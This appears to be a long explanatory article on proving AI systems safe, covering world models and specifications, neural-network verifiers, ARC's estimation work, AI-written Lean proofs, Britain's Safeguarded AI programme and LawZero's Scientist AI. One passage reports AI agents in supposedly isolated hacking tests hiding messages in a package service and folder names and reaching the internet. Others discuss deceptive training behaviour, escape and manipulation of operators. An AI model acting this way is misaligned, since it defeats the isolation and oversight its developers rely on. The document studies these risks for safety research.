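Even the chlorine rule does not rule out all harm. An AI could satisfy it by adding no chlorine, which would let bacteria through. The engineers could add a lower limit, but chlorine also reacts with dirt in the water to form other harmful chemicals, so they would need limits on those too. A chlorine reading is a proxy for safe water, and a powerful system may find ways nobody considered to meet the proxy while leaving the water unsafe.

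Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general definition of harm as a starting point. They rate outcomes from 0 to 1 and choose a default, the outcome that people would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome rated below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

Suppose an AI gives a patient a drug that leads to an outcome valued at 0.6, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The AI has harmed the patient if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5, even though it chose the worse drug in both cases. The definition of harm is precise, but whether an action meets it depends heavily on the default, which the definition leaves to the context. The paper says that putting the definition into practice in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

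Ammann replies that most applications need no general definition. Engineers can list the conditions that a particular system must never enter, and other AI systems can look for cases that the list misses. People can also read and debate the list, which they cannot do with values hidden in a neural network. This is convincing for a water plant but much less so for a general assistant, whose harms depend on who asks and what they do with the answer.

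A system must also be able to satisfy its specification completely. An AI that has to keep chlorine below a limit can succeed and stop, whereas one that has to make the water as pure as possible always has a reason to do more. The framework therefore excludes goals without an upper limit.

### People, viruses and opponents

Dickson's main objection is that a proof covers only a "severely simplified" picture of the world. Ammann agrees, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. The engineers do not need to know how much water people will use tomorrow if they are sure it will be between 200 and 900 litres a second. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and some things that cannot, is called a sound overapproximation. Such a model also reduces the need for perfect measurements of the starting conditions, another of Dickson's worries.

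A cautious model may rule out every controller. If the model includes every action the plant's staff could take, even emptying the whole chlorine tank into the water, no controller can be proved safe. If it excludes that action, the proof does not cover the case where somebody takes it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, because an exact model of a human being would amount to an AGI. They do not say how to choose a set that is wide enough to include what people actually do but narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

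The paper's cleverer reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, such a model is too. But nobody else might be able to read the AI's model. A safety proof also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would synthesise only what was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro then explained that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would just have to prove that it makes nothing else.

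That is far easier to prove, but it is hard to find in the original text, and it leaves the board to judge the biology. Researchers also couldn't make anything new until the board approved it. Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious, and want an AI that can verify for any sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

Ammann proposes something in between. She argues that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. They could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. The test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. She admits that it is too hard for current methods. It would miss some dangers, such as bacterial toxins that kill cells by making holes in them from outside.

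Gaps in a model are more serious when an intelligent opponent is looking for them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case in which OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking challenges, with each agent working alone in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in the service that installed software packages. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents wrote new ones in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of them used a previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

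A valid proof that agents without a shared channel cannot coordinate would not have helped, because nobody had thought of folder names as a channel. In the bound for the water plant, the 1% stood for bad luck, but when an opponent searches for omissions, the chance of harm depends on how many omissions there are and how hard the opponent looks. Lu and Bengio conclude that AI needs several layers of control, including independent checks and monitoring, and they treat Bengio's own Scientist AI as one of those layers.

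### Faults in the machine

A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the design of its landing software, but that verification could not establish whether a transistor would fail or whether the landing as a whole would succeed.

Attackers can also cause faults. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring rows. This can happen even if there is a correct proof that the program never writes to those neighbouring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

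Engineers can deal with ordinary breakdowns by including them in the world model. If each of two chlorine sensors fails one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But if the sensors come from the same faulty batch, both could fail as often as one time in a thousand.

To guard against deliberate attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the hardware too, starting with simple devices and building up to complex ones. A chip might have sensors for heat, radiation and movement, and erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. They list this as a problem for future research, and note that an attacker who only wants to disable a device could set off its defences on purpose. The owner would also need to know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication for this, which again relies on trustworthy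 hardware.

A safety proof also relies on the physics underlying the hardware. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such a proof would still be relevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues give a reply that is good for almost any machine: current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

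The framework offers less reassurance about a superintelligence. Ammann, who defends it, limits the framework to AI that is not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles just by thinking about them, so it does not extend to the most capable systems that anyone might build. She also describes it as a way to contain a powerful AI and extract useful work from it without changing its goals.

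### What undecidability rules out

Some critics think the project is mathematically impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) extended this result to the question of whether a program will cause harm.

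Their proof constructs, for any program T and any input I, a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem generalises the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

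These theorems rule out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program. They do not rule out a proof about one program, especially if its designers wrote it so that a proof would be easy. Consider this controller:

1. Ask the AI for a dose, and wait ten seconds at most.
2. If the answer is a number from 0 to 4, send it to the pump. Otherwise, send 2.
3. Go back to step 1.

A one-line proof shows that the program never sends the pump a number above 4, whatever the AI does, even if no method could ever predict the AI's answers. A checker can also respond "don't know", and the company can refuse to run any program that gets this response. The company will then reject some safe programs but never approve an unsafe one.

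Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of programs, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. People want it to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, with the whole state of the world as its input. This objection does not apply to the controller above, which leaves the AI as unrestricted as before. But the controller works only because the danger shows up in a single number. If the AI's output were a plan to end poverty, no simple test could tell whether the plan would hurt anyone. That difficulty comes from the specification and the world model, and would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

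*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from the theorem that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment after building it. It recommends that designers instead build AIs from a finite set of operations they have already proved safe, and ensure that each AI always stops.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with one fixed machine at one moment. A general AI will rewrite itself, and he proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor clever enough for the job would also need a supervisor. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its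 behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

A developer can require each new version to come with its own proof, and refuse to run any version without one, so nobody has to predict every possible change. This also avoids the Löbian obstacle that held up MIRI, because people decide to trust a fixed checker outside the AI, and the AI does not have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a sacrifice of generality, since the checker will block some safe improvements that a rival without a checker could adopt at once. His theorem is therefore a better argument that safety requires such a sacrifice than that safety is impossible.

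### Where a proof would help

The framework suits harms that people can define precisely, in systems that science understands well. Ammann gives electrical grids, supply chains and some kinds of research and development as examples. Software is the best case because the world model can be little more than a list of permitted inputs and possible actions by an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating old programs into safer programming languages and proving that the new version does the same job. They also propose computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or have a remote off switch.

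It is much less suited to harms that depend on particular people. Ammann does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open. She takes the same view of problems that depend on what individuals decide to do. Chaotic systems are also a poor fit. The joint paper's examples include stabilising the climate and a medical adviser whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely, but both look far out of reach by her standard.

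Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems as evidence that the framework is feasible, but argue that it is necessary because of frontier AI. The best reply is that proofs about ordinary systems could still limit what a dangerous AI can do. If power stations, laboratories and data centres ran on verified software, an escaped AI would have fewer things to attack. This would greatly improve safety even without any proof about the AI itself.

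But people operate those systems, and a superintelligence might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this danger and want secure hardware to enforce the rules so that no small group can break them. Somebody must still be able to change rules that turn out to be wrong, and a proof that the hardware followed the correct voting procedure would not show whether anyone had manipulated the voters.

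## What can be proved about AI systems today?

Nobody has yet combined a world model, a specification and a verifier into a safety proof for a powerful AI. Work on the separate parts has advanced at very different speeds. Programs that check neural networks are still used mainly on small ones, whereas AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

### A network with two neurons

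A typical artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs the total z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written max(z, 0).

Suppose a tiny network takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, and its output y is the sum of theirs:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = max(z₁, 0) + max(z₂, 0)

An engineer wants to prove that a network's output never exceeds 2.5. There are too many possible input readings to test each one, so verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output for the whole range of readings at once.

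1. The simplest version treats each neuron separately. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. That is true but too weak. It allows for both neurons reaching 2 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.
2. A better version keeps track of the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, max(z, 0) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. So y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The two x₂ terms have cancelled out, but the bound is still too weak.
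3. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If both totals are positive, y = 2x₁. If only z₁ is positive, y = x₁ + x₂, and if only z₂ is, y = x₁ − x₂. If neither is, y = 0. In every case y is at most 2, which completes the proof.

Splitting gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with each neuron, so 30 neurons can produce over a billion cases. Good verifiers therefore split only where the straight-line bounds are inconclusive.

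### How large a network?

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which came out in July. The main track had 3,373 problems, most with a time limit of a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It proved 1,982 of the properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182, settling about 94% of the problems.

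That figure is weak evidence of how a verifier would do on a network from industry, because the people who propose the problems choose ones of suitable difficulty. One long-standing set of problems concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and only five inputs. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished, but the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

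Because the network has only five inputs, engineers can say what it should do across whole regions of the sky. Nobody can do that for photographs, so the usual property to prove about an image network is that small changes to a given picture do not change its answer. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, and its problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the picture. Verifiers may not be able to prove much about this network, even though it is in the competition. In another set of problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

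Today's language models are transformers, and the competition includes some transformers too. One set consists of two transformers that classify pictures. They have at most 76,000 weights, and their designers cut the number of layers to make them easier to verify. Another set contains networks that generate pictures, including some transformers. These networks have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. The largest language models have trillions of weights, more than ten thousand times as many as any of these.

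Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. Kaulen did this with networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range would alter the answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

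The competition's language problems show that a proof may cover only a small part of a system. One set concerns whether a chatbot recognises when someone is asking if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier proves that the small network correctly classifies every point in a box containing the lists for several rewordings of the same question. The proof does not cover the language model, and the list for a new rewording could fall outside the box.

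Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe's Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AI can evidently write a very good verifier quickly, but this one relies mostly on known techniques, so it has much the same limits on size.

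### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, is looking for a method that is weaker than a proof but might work on much larger networks. ARC wants to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will misbehave.

For example, suppose the two-neuron network's two readings are now random and independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. Then z₁ and z₂ follow wider bell curves, and each neuron outputs 1/√π on average. The network's average output is therefore 2/√π, or about 1.13, which can be calculated without running the network. Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.01. Deeper networks are harder to analyse this way because the first layer's outputs don't follow a bell curve. ARC's method tracks the most important departures from that curve.

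ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this might matter for safety. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm goes off with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by running the system would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

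This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single fault can trigger all three, the alarm could go off as often as one time in a million, a trillion times the estimated rate. ARC proposes giving the estimating algorithm an explanation of the network that would reveal such links. The explanation could be as long as the network itself and incomprehensible to humans, provided the algorithm can use it.

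In 2025 ARC turned this into a definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that, roughly, every network has an explanation of reasonable length that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. That year ARC also found algorithms that compete with sampling on several simpler problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula comes out true.

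The first strong result for neural networks followed in 2026 with ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which covers simple networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N random runs, it sometimes estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer than one in N to within 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to make the code fast.

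These networks were untrained. Training gives a network the structure that makes it useful or dangerous, and ARC's method does not yet handle that structure. The technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained networks as a key challenge. It is also unknown whether the method can match sampling on very deep or narrow random networks.

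Critics doubt that the right explanations can be found even in principle. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, for example, considers an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. That motive makes no difference to its performance in training, so a search for the causes of good performance might leave it out. The search would have to include the motive without including everything else that makes no difference. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most such questions, but did not know whether critics would find them more comforting.

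In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The plan depends on explaining what a network does being not much harder than training it, which the director thinks is less likely than not. If the plan is going to fail, however, the director thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within six to twelve months. ARC has to beat random sampling, which is a much clearer test than MIRI had for its private research.

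### Programs that come with proofs

Ordinary software is easier to reason about than a neural network because somebody designed each step. In "vericoding", a person supplies a precise specification, an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a simple checker accepts or rejects the proof. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in English and accept whatever seems to work.

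Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The specification might at first require only that every number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. The checker would accept a correct proof for either version, so somebody has to notice that the first one omits this requirement.

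*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests AI models on about 12,500 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs. Success depended heavily on the language. On one set of 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny but 30.7% in Verus. On a different set of 4,006 tasks in Lean, it solved 38.0%, and all nine models together solved only 41.8%. This is probably partly because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to the author. Adding an English description of the task did not help.

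Models improved quickly on an older test, DafnyBench, in which they get finished programs missing the hints that the checker needs and must put the hints back. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in the 2025 one, and that the models together solved about 96%. The thesis also notes that DafnyBench does not test whether a model can repair a faulty specification or write proofs within a large existing codebase.

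All of these scores are from before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced Lean proofs millions of lines long, so they probably greatly understate what current models can do.

### Seventeen million lines

Checking a major theorem by computer used to take years of human work. Thomas Hales and a large team worked from 2003 to 2014 to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists it among formalised theorems, which now include Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote the formal proof of Fermat in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The human guidance consisted of remarks like "Push Mazur to be done soon", and the proof is 13 million lines long.

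The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still unproved when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to read, but volunteers checked it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct.

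The volunteers made four checks. They confirmed that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which was easy because experts had already vetted a version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is identical to the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

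Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, and Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of using a small trusted checker to judge an untrusted AI's work has therefore passed a very demanding test, at least in mathematics.

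Finding such proofs now takes much less human labour, but it still takes a great deal of computing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

### Choosing what to prove

The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal target for a machine. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for over 160 years, and Mathlib already contained a precise statement of it. The claim that an AI will not harm its users has neither an agreed meaning nor a precise statement.

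Even in mathematics, it is easy to get the statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also looks at 290 papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and reports that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily assume so.

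Someone would soon have noticed the faulty version of Fermat, because nobody can prove a false statement. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous. A useless program satisfies the one that allowed an empty list, so the proof succeeds and the programmer gets no warning. Safety specifications are likely to be too weak, since every harm that the developers forget makes the proof easier.

Mathematicians can sometimes use a proof as evidence that they stated the theorem correctly. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of Lean just for its definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that an AI proved the theorem from them. This is good evidence because mathematicians already believed the theorem,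 and a mistake in a definition would probably have made the formal statement false. With a new AI, nobody knows beforehand whether the safety claim is true, so a proof is much weaker evidence that the claim was stated correctly.

Easier proofs also help with writing specifications, because an AI can quickly work out what a draft permits and show its writers that an empty list would pass. The writers still have to recognise that this is a problem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI, but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage if people did it badly. Bad definitions in a shared library of safety specifications could do similar damage, because later proofs would rely on them.

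Success in mathematics is also only weak evidence that machines could find proofs about trained neural networks, because mathematicians tend to work on problems that they hope have a manageable proof. Proofs about trained networks might be far too long.

### Britain's £59 million attempt

The largest funded attempt to build the full framework is a government programme, *Safeguarded AI*. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

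The original plan had three parts. The first would create a language for world models and specifications, along with software for checking proofs. The second would train AI to help experts write the models and find the proofs, and ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to do this. The third would demonstrate the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The plan centred on a gatekeeper AI that would limit the risks of other AI agents.

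ARIA cancelled the second part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so models would probably soon have the abilities he had planned to fund, even without the funding. When he told colleagues that he was more likely than not to reject every applicant, the agency's technology chief suggested stopping the second part immediately.

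The £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, went to the modelling and checking tools. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the change. The original programme was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. She now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society harder to attack. It will fund some teams to verify critical software and others to try to break what those teams build. One early idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

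An earlier American military programme set a good precedent when its verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The work of writing such proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, but AI could now do much of this work.

The programme is still a long way from its original goal. In the most concrete work ARIA describes, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the supply of medicines, built mathematical models of their supply chains, and is now testing possible products with companies. This is useful preparation, but ARIA describes no AI that already runs a real system under a quantitative guarantee.

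ARIA's changes of direction fit the pattern in mathematics. It stopped funding AI that finds proofs, which the frontier labs were developing anyway, and put more money into tools for deciding what to prove. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Part of the programme therefore helps them find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. Another part is research into how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

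The Beneficial AI Foundation, Tegmark's nonprofit, works on similar problems with private money, and its researchers helped create the vericoding benchmark. Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed hardware that would run only proved software, and vericoding could make it practical to produce the proofs. Somebody would still have to write a specification for every program that people want to keep using.

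## Can an AI that only predicts be proved safe?

LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is meant to work without a mathematical specification of harm. The designers describe a harm in ordinary language, and the system estimates how likely an action is to cause it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm for anything that involves people and society.

If the description has more than one reading, the estimate should account for all of them. Suppose a rule forbids "injuring" anyone. The system assigns 20% probability to a broad reading, under which a proposed action has a 90% chance of injuring somebody, and 80% to a narrow reading, under which the chance is 1%. Its estimate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 18.8%, high enough to block the action under almost any sensible threshold.

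Such an estimate is worthless if the AI distorts it to pursue its own goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI trained in the right way can predict without having any such goal. Bengio likes to compare this kind of AI to a climate model, whose forecasts do not depend on whether people will react to them sensibly. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) treats agency as a mixture of intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. It proposes a system with high intelligence, limited ability to act and as little preference as possible.

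### A flat Earth in the training data

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet were flooded with pages claiming the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on it would repeat the claim unless its developers corrected it afterwards. Wiblin objected that current models are trained on plenty of conspiracy theories, yet their answers mostly contradict them. Bengio agreed, but said that models do pick up biases that most people share.

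LawZero wants to relabel the text before training starts. For example, the Flat Earth Society explains gravity by claiming in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. LawZero would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve a different format, factual syntax, for direct measurements, program outputs, proved theorems, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to work out. Engineers could choose the format for a whole database at once, so nobody would have to judge each sentence.

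The next component is the predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n), which is the probability a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from the prior P₀ and updating on D_n, the set of n relabelled records. The prior should favour simple explanations.

For example, even odds would be a generous starting point for the hypothesis that the Earth is flat. If the society is twice as likely to publish its claims when the Earth is flat as when it is round, their publication moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of flat. A million copies on other websites add almost nothing, because people would copy the claims either way. A satellite measurement that is 10,000 times more likely if the Earth is round then brings the odds to 2 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.02%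 that the Earth is flat.

Real evidence is much messier, so another trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes that might explain a record. For the society's claims, it might propose that the members distrust official science, or that the belief holds the group together. It must always include the possibility that the claim is true. The predictor then assigns each proposal a probability, and the system can average its answer over several sets of proposals. The explainer is allowed to produce misleading arguments because the predictor evaluates them.

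Making the system consider whether every claim is true gives the predictor practice with factual syntax even in politics or psychology, where the data contain little except what people say. The method is most open to doubt in these fields, because "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X", and both meanings would predict much the same text. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would also have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and would usually complicate the explanation of the data, but they list this as an assumption that needs testing. It seems weakest where well-informed people all make the same mistake. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would fail by being unsure, which would be fairly safe, but a predictor that had learned the wrong meaning could also be confidently wrong.

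### Withholding an answer

A user who asks the finished system whether the Earth is flat should get a probability close to zero. Before releasing this answer, the scaffold (ordinary software that puts questions to the predictor) applies a guardrail. It asks the predictor how likely a given harm H is if the answer is released and how likely it is if the system gives no answer, then compares the two using log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead. An answer about the flat Earth has practically no effect on the likelihood of any serious harm, so the scaffold releases it.

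LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a more dangerous example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, which raises the log-odds by about 3.7. A threshold of 0.7 on that increase, which allows the odds to roughly double, would block the answer.

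The comparison assumes that not answering is the cautious choice. Someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together may be harmed if the system doesn't answer, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, and the effects multiply, the odds end up about 21,000 times higher. A one-in-a-million danger becomes a 2% danger, even though every answer was far below the threshold. The paper therefore separately assumes that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total risk within an acceptable limit. Anyone who used the system would have to check that this assumption holds in their own case.

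### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for their results.

Such rewards are dangerous even when they are given for accuracy. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then throwing the game. An AI trained with rewards for accurate forecasts would have a similar incentive to make its forecasts come true, and might also gain by making the world easier to forecast. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a world without people would be very easy to forecast.

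Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of past records. Its developers would not be allowed to score it on what happened after its release, or to use such scores to choose between saved versions. They could add later events to the data for a new predictor, as ordinary records. The predictor would still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on those forecasts. The rule may be hard to keep, since developers usually judge a model by what happens when people use it. For example, a lab would break the rule if it trained ten predictors and kept the one its customers liked best, even if it left its training code unchanged.

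Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers swapped in the same way. Write ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) for the probability that training step t turns the predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}).

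In words, swapping equally likely futures makes no difference to how training proceeds.

In one of the paper's examples, a predictor that itself has this symmetry cannot steer a counter towards 10. The counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor without the symmetry could steer the counter by forecasting a probable rise below 10 and a probable fall above it. But if up and down are mirror images, a predictor with the symmetry that forecasts a 70% chance of a rise at −5 must forecast a 70% chance of a fall at 5. It therefore cannot push the counter upwards from both places, as steering towards 10 would require.

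The predictor could still steer the counter towards zero, because that pattern is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also require only the training process to be symmetric. An individual predictor can break the symmetry by making larger or more frequent errors in one direction, and almost certainly will at the start. Consequence invariance therefore removes one reason for a predictor to steer the world, but does not guarantee that it never will.

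### Theorem 5.26

Training is partly random, so the same recipe can produce many different predictors. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of getting a dangerous one:

ν_t(𝒜) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- H is a harm that the designers have described, such as the system escaping human oversight.
- A_safe is the largest increase in the log-odds of H that they will accept from using the system with its guardrail, compared with a system that never answers.
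- 𝒜 is the set of dangerous predictors, those that would cause a larger increase than A_safe.
- t is the number of training steps so far, and ν_t(𝒜) is the probability that the predictor at that point belongs to 𝒜.
- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any "loss band" at t = 0, when the network's weights are still random. The loss J(Q) measures how far Q is from P_n, and a band contains all the predictors whose losses fall within an interval of width Δ.
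- C_bad is a number large enough that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band by more than this.

The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell at the start and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell later. The average over any mixture of bands that training reaches has the same upper bound. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is also a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless.

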